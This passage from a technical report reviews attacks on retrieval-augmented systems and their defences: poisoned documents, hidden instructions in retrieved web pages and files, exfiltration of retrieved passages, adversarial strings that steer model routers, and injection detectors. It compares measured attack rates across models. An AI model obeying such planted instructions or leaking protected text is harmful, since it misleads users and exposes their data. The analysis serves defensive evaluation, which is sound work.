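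An attacker who expects these stages can plan for them. Nie and colleagues wrote false documents in which each part makes sense on its own and answers the question, then adjusted the wording to score well with both a retriever and a reranker. The attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full pipeline, averaging 91% for three 7B models (Qwen2.5, Vicuna and Llama 2) and 93% for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max. The attack was somewhat less successful with late chunking, which computes vectors from the whole document before cutting it, but it still succeeded at least 70% of the time with 128-character chunks.

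The attacker in the main tests had open models of the same type as those in the target system, though not the system's own weights. An attacker who guessed the wrong type might do worse. The paper describes the reranker score as the most important component of the attack, but in its own results, removing the component that keeps each chunk coherent reduced success more. Success on GPT-4o fell to 43% without the coherence component and to 56% without the reranker score.

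The way these studies count success may also exaggerate the danger. Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model's response contains the false answer, so a response that mentions 24 episodes only to reject that number would count. In the pipeline without reranking, 88% of GPT-4o's responses to Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG counted as successful attacks and 33% contained the correct answer, so at least a fifth must have done both.

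Neither study tested DenialRAG with a reranker. Rerankers tend to favour short passages that answer the question directly, like DenialRAG's, so it might survive reranking better than PoisonedRAG did.

### Combining word matching with vectors

Retrieval that uses only vectors gives an attacker one score to raise. Hybrid retrieval adds a second score for matching words. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested whether this makes poisoning harder, using the formula

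score = *α* × (vector similarity) + (1 − *α*) × (word-matching score),

with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The attack used two documents, one harmless-looking and one containing the harmful content. Thornton altered their wording step by step until their vectors resembled those of the target question. In a collection of 67,941 posts from a security forum, vector-only retrieval returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks (38%). Hybrid retrieval never returned both, with *α* at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, because the altered texts shared too few words with the question. Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

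The protection disappeared when Thornton optimised the documents for both scores at once. Hybrid retrieval then returned both documents in all 25 trials. The paper reports a success rate of 20% to 44% for this attack because it uses a stricter measure, which also requires the documents to stay out of the results for most harmless questions. The original attack on vector-only retrieval succeeded 6% of the time by that measure, so the 20% to 44% should not be compared with the earlier 38%. The new trials also searched only 2,000 documents, which gave the planted ones less competition.

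On a second collection, a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, hybrid retrieval returned both documents in all 25 trials, even though Thornton had not optimised them for word matching. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions. An attacker who did not mind being noticed could still have put false text into the prompt.

Hybrid retrieval therefore stopped one kind of attack on one collection. It would probably be less effective against passages like DenialRAG's, which use ordinary language and repeat the question's key terms, because they would score well on both measures.

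### Keeping the passages apart inside the model

Another defence stops a false passage from affecting how the generator represents the other passages. Language models use attention, which lets the internal representation of each token draw on the tokens before it. In an ordinary RAG prompt, the representation of one passage can therefore depend on an earlier, false one. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block attention between passages. Tokens in a passage can draw only on the instructions and on earlier tokens in the same passage. The question and the answer can still draw on everything.

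The table shows how often three models gave the attacker's answer when one of five passages was false.

| Model | Attention | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Ordinary | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| Llama 8B | Sparse | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 84% | 81% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | Sparse | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| Llama 70B | Ordinary | 59% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 70B | Sparse | 40% | 23% | 18% |

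Sparse attention lowered every rate, but the size of the effect is less certain, because the paper's appendices list 25% and 27% for Llama 8B on Natural Questions under what appear to be the same conditions as the 17% above. The reason for the improvement is also unclear. Dekel and colleagues argue that false passages distort the representations of genuine ones, but their main test placed the false passage last, where no genuine passage could attend to it. Some of the benefit must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the false passage can no longer attend to the genuine ones.

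Sparse attention is a weaker defence against several false documents than against one. When two of the five passages were false, Llama 8B with sparse attention gave the attacker's answer to 63% of the HotpotQA questions. The rate was 32% with RAGDefender alone, a filter that looks for suspicious similarities between passages. With one false passage, sparse attention did better, at 41% compared with 70% for RAGDefender. Using both gave 28% with two false passages and 50% with one.

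Dekel and colleagues found that when the prompt contained only genuine, relevant passages, sparse attention lowered accuracy on HotpotQA questions from 78% to 71% for Llama 8B, from 78% to 75% for Qwen 7B, and from 79% to 73% for Mistral 7B. Under attack, it raised Llama's accuracy from 15% to 23%. If *f* is the share of questions with a false passage in the prompt, Llama's gains and losses balance when 8*f* = 7(1 − *f*), or *f* ≈ 47%. This is only a rough guide, because the two tests used different passages. Few companies would face attacks on nearly half their questions, so the case for the defence depends on how much more harm an answer chosen by an attacker does than an ordinary mistake, and the difference could be large for a password page.

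Fine-tuning with sparse attention on 1,000 examples recovered the lost accuracy, bringing Llama to 92%, Qwen to 79% and Mistral to 80%. These examples also came from HotpotQA, and the models with ordinary attention were not trained on them, so Llama's large gain may come partly from training on the question format. The test also contained no false passages, so it did not measure whether the fine-tuned models still resist attacks.

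Sparse attention requires changing the model's internal calculations, which providers of hosted models do not allow. A company that runs its own open model can make the change.

### Whether size predicts susceptibility

The two Llama models give the most direct comparison of sizes. With ordinary attention, the 70B model gave the attacker's answer less often than the 8B model, by 2 to 9 percentage points with five passages and 7 to 14 points with ten. Size therefore seems to help somewhat, but changing the attention mechanism helped more. The 8B model with sparse attention resisted better than the 70B model without it on all three question sets.

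Models of the same size can also differ more than this. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B gave the false answer 81% of the time and Llama 8B 47%, although the Qwen3 figure excludes questions on which the model ran out of space before answering.

The comparison between vendors is harder to interpret because Zhurekbay and colleagues give no sizes for the OpenAI models. Averaged over all five attacks, GPT-5.2 gave the false answer 73% of the time, about as often as Mistral 7B (74%) and Llama 3.1 8B (75%), while GPT-4o did so only 46% of the time. Ranking models by a single attack can be misleading, since GPT-5.2 looks safer than Mistral under DenialRAG but far more vulnerable under PIA-direct.

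Thornton also placed harmful documents directly in the prompts of five models. Llama 4 followed them in 14 of 15 scenarios, the highest rate of the five, and GPT-5.3 in 7 of 15. Even the smallest version of Llama 4 has about 109 billion parameters, so its result does not show how small models would behave. With only 15 scenarios, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 70–99% for Llama 4 and 25–70% for GPT-5.3.

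On this evidence, a model's size only weakly predicts how easily false documents mislead it. The model family, the wording of the attack and the stages before the generator can each matter more. But small models seem to be at a disadvantage when a defence, such as InstructRAG, depends on their own judgement. The help desk's company would learn more by planting several differently worded false pages in a private copy of its index than by comparing parameter counts.

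## Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A planted document can contain instructions as well as false facts. It might tell the model to praise a product, leave out a warning or send a file somewhere. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never writes to the model directly and instead relies on the system to add the text to its prompt. The danger is greatest where agents have tools, because an injected instruction could then cause harmful actions as well as misleading answers. For example, it could make the help desk's writer send an email that nobody asked for.

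### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Suppose the help desk's index contains an old ticket from a customer in Lyon, who described a paper jam and added "Please reply in French." An employee asks in English how to clear a paper jam. The retriever returns the ticket because it covers the same subject, and the 4B generator answers in French. The generator has followed a genuine request from a different conversation, even though nobody attacked the system.

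The ticket reaches the generator in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions, and only training helps the model tell the two apart. Special tokens usually mark where each part begins, but the model has to learn to heed them. A database offers a stronger guarantee, because a program can send it a command and a customer's text separately, and the database will never run the text as a command. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to the lack of any such mechanism in applications that combine both kinds of text in one prompt.

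An employee who asks how to set up a printer wants the instructions in the manual, so training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would not solve the problem. The model has to infer from wording and context whom each instruction is meant for, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### How common hidden instructions are on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. This is a minimum, since a phrase search misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, and about 87% of these were invisible to human visitors. Some were in parts of the page that browsers never display, and others in text the same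 colour as the background.

Most of these instructions would do a help desk little harm. Many came from site owners who wanted to disrupt or turn away AI crawlers. One such owner instructed the AI to print the word "cabbage" five million times. About 1,500 instructions were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for instance by demanding a positive review or promoting a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets such as passwords or the developer's instructions.

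The help desk's researcher would therefore rarely find a dangerous instruction if it opened web pages at random. But it opens the websites of particular customers, and an attacker who wants a customer's contract could put an instruction on one of those sites.

### Four measurements

Four studies from 2026 report how often models follow injected instructions. The studies gave the models very different tasks, and the rates for small models range from 0% to almost 90%.

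Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained 100 of the injections they had found. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each response and counted an attack as successful if the model followed the injected instruction instead of writing the summary.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that run shell commands. They gave 19 models up to 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or organising files, and placed 56 attacks in the files and program output that the agents would read. GPT-4o-mini judged from the record of each run whether the injection had influenced the agent. Separately, code checked for evidence of the attack, such as a changed password file.

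In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), the models turned industrial documents into structured records, for example by extracting prices from a supplier's offer. The attack instruction was inside the source document in some trials and at the end of the prompt in the others. A program searched the output for markers planted with each attack.

The fourth study, *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026), sent 94 attack prompts directly to ten models of 1B to 7B parameters, without using retrieved text. Many of the prompts told the model to drop its rules and produce restricted content. Another language model judged whether each response complied, and people checked some of its decisions.

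| Study | Task | Sign of success | Models under 10B | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Summarise a web page | Model follows the instruction, judged by people | 4.2% for three models up to 8B | 1.2% for large models, 0.6% for medium-sized and 0.6% for closed ones |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Complete a task in a shell | Judge model / program checks | Llama 3.2 3B: 29.9% / 16.2%; Qwen3 4B: 10.4% / 6.9%; Llama 3.1 8B: 22.0% / 13.9% | 3.2–41.9% / 5.6–36.2% |
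| Watson and colleagues | Turn a document into a record | Planted sign appears in the output | Mistral 7B: 83.8%; Llama 3.1 8B: 85.5%; Qwen2.5 7B: 89.7% | GPT-4o: 55.8%; Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7% |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Respond to an attack prompt | Judge model finds compliance | Qwen3 1.7B: 71.3%; Gemma 3 1B: 62.8%; six models of 3B to 7B: 0% | None tested |

Watson and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 5 in their results but Claude 4.6 Sonnet in their list of models, so it is unclear which one they tested.

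The rates in the table come from fixed attack texts, so they probably understate the risk from a persistent attacker. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports injections that worked on only a few percent of tasks when reused unchanged but succeeded up to 95.41% of the time after an automated attacker revised them in response to the agent's behaviour.

### Whether smaller models are easier to inject

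The web-page test gives the clearest sign that small models are at a disadvantage. The gap was widest when the models received plain text, where small models followed 8.0% of the injections and the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that could reveal that a sentence was hidden. Many RAG systems store documents as plain text, so the 8.0% rate is probably more relevant to the help desk than the overall 4.2%. Small models also pointed out the injection less often, in 4.8% of runs compared with 25.1% for closed models.

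The rate did not keep falling with size above 8B. Large models (70B and above) followed the instruction in 14 of 1,200 runs and medium-sized ones in 12 of 2,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Resistance to injection did not vary consistently with model size in the shell-agent tests. The larger model was more resistant in both the Llama and Gemma families, but Qwen2.5 32B followed injections more often than Qwen2.5 14B, and Qwen3 4B, from a newer generation, did so less often than either. The judge counted attacks as successful in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's task and completed both.

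Watson and colleagues found a much larger gap, but they compared three small open models with two closed products from different companies. The models therefore differ in training as well as size, and OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. Claude would be by far the safest choice among these five, but its size may not be the reason.

Jaiswal and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 31% to 71% of the time on the four models below 2B parameters and never on the six larger ones. Despite this split, they conclude that size alone does not explain safety. The split would be strong evidence for an effect of size if the zero success rates were reliable, but there are good reasons to doubt them.

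Large models are also vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its final response. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. The competition did not focus on small models, so these rates cannot be compared with the ones in the table.

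### How Mistral 7B scored both 0% and 83.8%

Jaiswal and colleagues report no successful attacks on Mistral 7B in 94 attempts, while Watson and colleagues report a success rate of 83.8%. The two tests may have used different releases of the model, but differences in how the tests worked can explain most of the gap.

One difference is what the attacks asked for. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous or illegal requests, which were common among Jaiswal and colleagues' prompts. It doesn't teach a model to refuse an instruction to change a price or leave out a line in a product record. A model could therefore be very good at refusing harmful requests and still obey almost every harmless-looking instruction in a document.

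The studies also treated missing answers differently. Mistral 7B and Phi-3 often returned empty responses, which Jaiswal and colleagues counted as safe. The researchers attribute these to a safety mechanism inside the model, but a fault in the software running the model could also produce them. They had technical problems in their separate jailbreak test, where they left out several models because of missing responses, timeouts and interruptions. They do not report how many of the 94 responses were empty. Even if all 94 were proper refusals, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 3%, and this upper limit rises as the number of usable responses falls.

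The jailbreak results cast doubt on the other 0% scores too. Llama 3.2 3B, which also scored 0% on the 94 injection prompts, complied with 36 of the 52 jailbreak prompts it completed (69%). Qwen3 1.7B, the most vulnerable model on the injection prompts, complied with only 8 of 55 (15%). Qwen3 4B, another model that scored 0%, completed none of its 73 jailbreak prompts.

Watson and colleagues' figure may also be too high because it combines instructions inside the document with instructions at the end of the prompt, and only the first kind resembles an injection in retrieved text. Across all five models, the first kind worked 57.0% of the time and the second 73.2%. The paper does not give separate rates for Mistral. But if each kind made up half of Mistral's trials, instructions inside the document must have worked at least 67.6% of the time, even if every instruction at the end of the prompt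 worked.

Some attacks instructed the model to correct a supposed factual error in the document. These worked on GPT-4o every time and on Claude in 45% of trials, although Claude resisted nearly all the other attacks. A model that accepts such a correction may simply be treating the document as a source, much as Mistral 7B did when it repeated the false claims planted by DenialRAG. Other attacks instructed the model to omit an item or break the required format, which a weak model might do anyway. Watson and colleagues produced 150 records without an injection but did not check whether they were correct, so their results cannot show how often this happened.

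The 83.8% figure is still more useful to a company considering Mistral 7B, because it comes from a task that resembles what a RAG system does. The 0% figure mainly shows that the model did not produce restricted content in response to one set of prompts.

Attack success rates differ widely between tasks, even for a single release such as Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks on it succeeded in 85.5% of Watson and colleagues' trials and, by the judge's count, in 22.0% of Nguyen and colleagues' runs. In the web-page test, its rate was at most 12.5%, because attacks succeeded 50 times in total across the three small models, each of which completed 400 runs.

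### Resistance and inability

A low success rate can mean that a model ignored the instruction, or that it tried to follow it and failed. An injection has to pass through three stages, so that

P(success) = P(read) × P(adopted given read) × P(carried out given adopted).

Suppose two help desk agents always read a web page containing a hidden instruction to forward a contract. Agent A tries to follow the instruction 60% of the time but uses the email tool correctly in only 20% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 12% of the time. Agent B tries to follow it 20% of the time and completes it in 90% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 18% of the time. Agent A is three times as likely to try to follow the instruction, and the attack succeeds less often against it only because it is worse at using the email tool. If the company fine-tuned Agent A to use tools as well as Agent B, the attack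 would succeed 54% of the time.

In the web-page test, small models failed to produce a usable response in 16.2% of runs, compared with 14.2% for medium-sized models, 12.0% for large ones and 3.9% for closed ones. Most of these runs failed because the page was too long for the model's context window. When Khodayari and colleagues supplied the complete server response, including headers and code, only 0.2% of injections worked across all models, but 25.8% of runs ended in an error. Excluding failed runs raises the overall injection success rate from 4.2% to 5.0% for small models and from 1.2% to 1.3% for large ones, so the gap remains.

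The shell-agent test shows more about the last stage because the judge could count an agent as compromised as soon as it began to act on the instruction, while the program checks required a finished result. The table also gives the share of tasks each model completed without an attack, according to the same judge.

| Model | Compromised, by the judge | Compromised, by program checks | Tasks completed without an attack |
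|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 10.4% | 6.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | 9.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 18.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% |

For Llama 3.2 3B, the checks found a little over half as many successful attacks as the judge did. For GPT-5, the two counts were almost equal. The most likely explanation is that the 3B model often started the attacker's task but could not finish it, just as it failed most of its ordinary tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 runs where the two measures disagreed, partial compliance was the most common reason the judge reported an attack that the checks had missed.

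Qwen3 4B is a better candidate for real resistance. It completed 65.0% of its ordinary tasks, more than Llama 3.1 8B, but was compromised less than half as often on both measures.

Neither measure is precise. In a sample of 219 runs, chosen partly because automatic judges had disagreed about them, GPT-4o-mini as a judge missed 24 of the 60 cases in which people thought the agent had complied. The program checks can wrongly count an agent as complying when its normal work resembles the attack. Runs that end early can also lower a model's rate for reasons unrelated to safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate by the judge's count, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit had cut its runs short.

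The rates also depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple shell program and repeated them on the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. The researchers did not run this test on the small open models.

### Getting private documents out

Retrieved passages are part of the prompt, so a user can ask the generator to repeat them. Someone writing to the help desk could ask a question about pay and add a request to copy out all the reference material word for word. Each question retrieves only a few passages, but an attacker could collect a large part of the index by asking about one subject after another.

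An attacker who cannot write to the help desk could plant the instruction in a document or on a web page. When an employee's question retrieves that text, the model could follow the instruction and copy the other retrieved passages to a place the attacker can read, such as an outgoing email. This attack requires a tool or some other way to send data out of the system, whereas the direct request needs only the chat window.

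Watson and colleagues included attacks that told the model to reveal information it should have left out of the record. Across the five models, these attacks worked 58% of the time when the instructions were inside the document and 72% when they were at the end of the prompt. The overall rate was 65%, but GPT-4o's was 40% and Claude's 2%, so the three small models must have averaged about 94%. The information was already in the document the model was processing, so the test measures how readily a model discloses protected text, not how much of an index an attacker could collect.

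Recognising the attack did not always prevent the leak. In one trial, Claude added a warning that the document contained a suspicious internal section, but quoted the confidential reference number in the warning.

A stronger model may also copy long passages more accurately, in which case better instruction-following would make extraction easier. The comparison between Claude and the small models suggests the opposite, but it used short texts and included only one model with a very low rate.

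The most dependable protection is to keep restricted text out of the prompt. If the retriever searches only documents that the user is allowed to open, a request to repeat the passages reveals nothing the user couldn't already read. The help desk serves both customers and staff, so it would have to apply this rule before every search. With a single shared index and no access rules, protection would depend on a 4B model withholding the restricted text.

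### Limiting what the model may do afterwards

Some defences try to make the model less likely to obey hidden instructions. Nguyen and colleagues tested several on five models, using attacks and tasks on which the models were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time. Telling the model to follow only the user's original request, and repeating this after everything it read, reduced the rate to 14.3%. Marking the start and end of all outside text reduced it to 25.7%. The repeated reminder worked best on Qwen3 4B, where it cut the rate to 1.4%, so prompt-based defences can work on small models. The side effects varied, and Gemma 3 12B's task completion rate was 16.9 percentage points lower with the reminder than without it.

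Another option is to retrain the model to resist injection. In a separate set of tests, Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained this way, reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8B parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70B. Each of these defences still lets some attacks through, as do small models that try to detect injections before the main model reads them.

A company can also assume that the model will sometimes obey hidden instructions, and use rules outside the model to control which actions go ahead. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a list of permissions that covers only what the task requires. CaMeL uses ordinary program code to carry out the user's request, gives the untrusted text only to a separate, isolated model, and controls where data may go.

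Nguyen and colleagues adapted both ideas to their shell agents and found no measurable benefit. The attack success rate did not clearly change in nine of ten comparisons and rose in the tenth. Progent also reduced task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where they measured it. They limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, which did not include all of CaMeL. Permissions are also hard to apply to a shell, because one tool can do almost anything. An agent that must edit a settings file needs permission to do so, and a rule that allows the user's change cannot easily block the attacker's.

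The help desk's tools are narrower, which should make rules easier to write. For the customer whose March invoice shows the wrong address, the planner could set the list of steps before any agent opens a web page, so that nothing on the page can add a step. The researcher could read the customer's website without access to email or any other tool that sends data out. It could then pass on a form with fields for the address and contract number, and program code could reject anything that does not fit. The writer could send email only to the address in the customer's record, a limit that also helps against altered model files, and a person could approve any message with an attachment.

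With these rules in place, a hidden instruction to send the contract to a stranger would fail even if the researcher and the writer both tried to obey it. The drawback is that a customer who asks for a copy to go to her accountant would have to wait for an employee. The rules also have to cover web access, because a tool that can open any web address can send data out inside the address itself. The researcher should therefore be able to open only sites on an approved list.

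As with a backdoored model, permissions cannot protect the content of an allowed action. If the hidden text claims that the customer has moved, the researcher may enter a false address in the correct field, and the reply will give the intended recipient false information. The attacks that worked every time on GPT-4o were of this kind. The help desk should confirm the new address with the customer, using contact details it already holds, before changing the invoice.

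## Small models as routers and injection detectors

A router selects which model receives a message, and an injection detector screens passages before they enter the prompt. Both act before the receiving model can read a hidden instruction, whereas rules on tool use take effect afterward. Because both must process every message or passage, companies often use small models for these jobs, which are fast and cheap to run.

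The main model usually cannot correct a mistake by the router or the injection detector. If the help desk's router sends a complicated contract question to the 4B generator, the 8B agents never receive it. If a detector removes the only passage that gives the payroll office's extension, the generator has to answer without it.

### How a router decides

A typical router chooses between a weak model and a strong model, which gives better answers but costs more. The router gives each message *x* a score *s(x)*, often the estimated probability that the strong model would give the better answer. The operator sets a threshold *τ*, and the router sends the message to the strong model if *s(x)* ≥ *τ* and to the weak one otherwise.

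Suppose the help desk's threshold is 0.25. The question about connecting a laptop to the printer scores 0.12 and goes to the generator, while the complaint about the March invoice scores 0.41 and goes to the agents. If the generator costs 1 cent per message and the agents cost 10 cents, 1,000 messages split evenly cost 500 × 1 + 500 × 10 = 5,500 cents, or $55. If something pushed every score above 0.25, all 1,000 messages would go to the agents and cost $100.

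Operators usually set the threshold from a sample of messages, for example at the median score, so that half go to each model. An unrepresentative sample can eliminate the savings even without an attacker. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that thresholds set on conversations from a public chatbot site sent about 98% of exam and maths questions to the strong model.

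### Sending easy questions to the expensive model

The main experiments in that January 2025 paper tested whether a user can control the router's choice. The researchers attacked four open-source routers. One compares the question with earlier questions for which people had judged the models' answers. Another, based on matrix factorization, represents each model and each question as a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. The third is a fine-tuned BERT, a small text classifier, and the fourth is Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to rate difficulty.

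Llama 3.1 8B was the strong model in three of the four pairs, with a 4-bit version of Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B or Llama 2 7B as the weak one. The fourth pair was GPT-4 and Mixtral. Mixtral has several times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, so "strong" here refers to answer quality, not size.

The attack raises the router's score by adding a short string of tokens to the question. The same string works on many questions, and the model that answers the question mostly ignores it. Instructing the router to treat a question as complex did not work well, probably because these routers compute a score rather than follow instructions.

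When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the attack sent the strong model between 73% and 100% of the questions that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. The rate was at least 90% in 10 of the 12 combinations of router and question set, and no question moved from the strong model to the weak one. Strings prepared on a different router were less reliable, redirecting between 16% and 82% of the questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

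The answers did not get noticeably worse, and they improved where the strong model was much better than the weak one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% for Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, and from 62–68% to 85–90% with GPT-4 as the strong model. The exact gain is uncertain because each test used only 100 questions, and the 63–67% is higher than the 57% that the paper reports for Llama 3.1 8B alone. A user might therefore attack the router to run up the company's bill or to get better answers than they have paid for.

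Shafran and colleagues also tried their strings on three commercial routers, set to choose between models such as GPT-4o and Mixtral. On Unify, the attack multiplied the cost of 72 questions by about 1.7. On OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings moved every question to GPT-4o and raised the cost more than eightfold, but the others had no effect. The attack worked less well on NotDiamond, where it moved 15% to 21% of the weak model's questions to the strong model, although NotDiamond already sent 82% of all questions to the strong model. These services may have changed since then.

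### Sending questions to the weaker model

An attacker may also want the opposite, either to make other people's answers worse or to send a harmful question to a model that is less likely to refuse it. In January 2026, *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) tested all three aims on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one.

The average attack success rate above 80% given in the paper's conclusion fits only the attacks that raise costs. On the maths problems, the nine combinations of router and attack method average an 80% success rate for raising costs and 47% for lowering quality. For harmful prompts, the average is 33%. Adding text to a question tends to make it look more complex, which helps an attacker who wants it sent to the strong model and hinders one who wants it sent to the weak model. Two attacks meant to send harmful prompts to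 Mixtral slightly increased the share that the Llama-based router sent to GPT-4o.

When such an attack does work, it can greatly increase the number of harmful answers. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the 250 harmful prompts in the test, and Mixtral to 76%. If a share *w* of the prompts goes to Mixtral, the system's expected rate of harmful answers is 76*w* + 10.4(1 − *w*) percent. The most effective attack on the matrix factorization router raised *w* from 50% to 96.2%, so the formula predicts a rise from 43.2% to 73.5%. The measured rates were 42.8% and 73.4%, and the whole increase came from the router sending more prompts to Mixtral.

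The attack on answer quality is less realistic for the help desk because the attacker must be able to intercept and change other people's messages, and a customer can normally add text only to their own.

### What "100% detection" measures

Zhang and colleagues' defence, RerouteGuard, is a small text encoder that checks each query before the router receives it. It compares the query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. The check takes 0.009 seconds, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the routers.

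The paper's conclusion reports a detection accuracy of 100% and an average false-positive rate below 4%. Accuracy normally means the share of correct decisions across both attacks and ordinary queries. In a test with equal numbers of each, a detector that catches every attack but wrongly blocks a share *f* of ordinary queries has an accuracy of 1 − *f*/2, which is 98% when *f* is 4%.

The paper's introduction clarifies the figure by giving 100% as the detection rate (the share of attacks caught) and putting false positives below 2.5%. The abstract gives an accuracy of over 99%. In the detailed results, accuracy rounds to 1.00 in 11 of 12 tests, so RerouteGuard evidently caught almost every attack and blocked few ordinary queries. Accuracy was 96% on complex but harmless questions, where errors matter more because those are the questions a company pays for a strong model to answer.

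The attacks in these tests used new strings but came from the same three methods as the training examples. Attackers who had full knowledge of RerouteGuard and adapted to it still succeeded about 30% of the time. General-purpose filters performed much worse than RerouteGuard. Llama Guard 3-1B did no better than chance, and Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, a small injection and jailbreak detector, flagged nearly all ordinary queries.

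A company can also make routing depend less on the message itself. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing the choice on information the application controls, such as the type of task and the customer's account. The help desk could route invoice complaints by the web form the customer used. The paper also warns against retraining a router on its own past decisions without checks, since an attacker who sends enough queries could gradually bias it. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. A spending limit per customer would cap the loss.

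### An injection detector with half a billion parameters

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents nokast-secureRAG, an injection detector built from Qwen2.5 0.5B and a LoRA adapter. The detector reads the question and the retrieved text together, writes a short explanation, and labels the text safe, suspicious or malicious.

Rai, an independent researcher, published the results in October 2026. A 35B model generated 5,233 examples, and a 120B model from another family labelled them again without access to the original labels. The labels matched for 95.0% of the examples. Rai trained the detector on 3,835 of the examples with matching labels and tested it on 659 others.

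| Detector | Malicious examples caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG (0.5B) | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| The same model before training | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |

Training clearly improved the 0.5B model's results, but the test was biased in its favour. The same 35B model wrote both the training and test examples, often reusing the same attack wording in a different document. Rai also removed 81 of the 740 test examples because the two large models disagreed about them, and these were probably among the hardest.

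A separate test used 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and malicious in the other. An order to delete all previous output, for example, is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article. The detector labelled both halves correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI. However, it rarely needed the question. When Rai hid the question in the main test, the detector still caught 98.7% of malicious examples, with 3.8% false alarms.

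The median delay for a single request was 293 to 404 milliseconds, depending on the software that ran the model, against a target of under 100. The detector spends most of that time writing the explanation. The paper also reports 37 milliseconds, but this is the average time per item when the detector processes 32 at once.

In the only test on unfamiliar attacks, Rai gave the detector 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG. It caught 0.7% of them, while the untrained model caught 14.3%. Rai points out that these passages contain false facts and no instructions, so they fall outside the detector's purpose. This is a fair explanation, but a company could easily assume that the detector covers false facts, because one of the four attack types in its training data is called "poisoning". Rai did not test the detector on injections from an outside source or against attackers who adapt to it.

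### Ten malicious passages among 10,000

Nearly half of Rai's test examples were malicious. A real index would contain few malicious passages or none, so a larger share of alerts would be false at the same error rates. Suppose the help desk's index holds 10,000 passages, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious passages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
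|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 199.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,790.2 |

On average, the detector raises about 9.5 true alerts and 200 false ones, so only 4.5% of its alerts (9.5 / 209.3) are correct. In a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless passages, 98% would be correct. Catching every attack would barely help, because it would raise the number of true alerts only to 10 and leave the 200 false ones. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alerts, and roughly half of all alerts would then be correct.

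If the system silently drops flagged passages, false alarms also affect ordinary users. When a question retrieves five harmless passages and the errors are independent, the detector removes at least one with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The errors would probably be concentrated in certain documents. A detector that misclassifies the printer manual's instructions as an attack would hide that manual from everyone who needed it.

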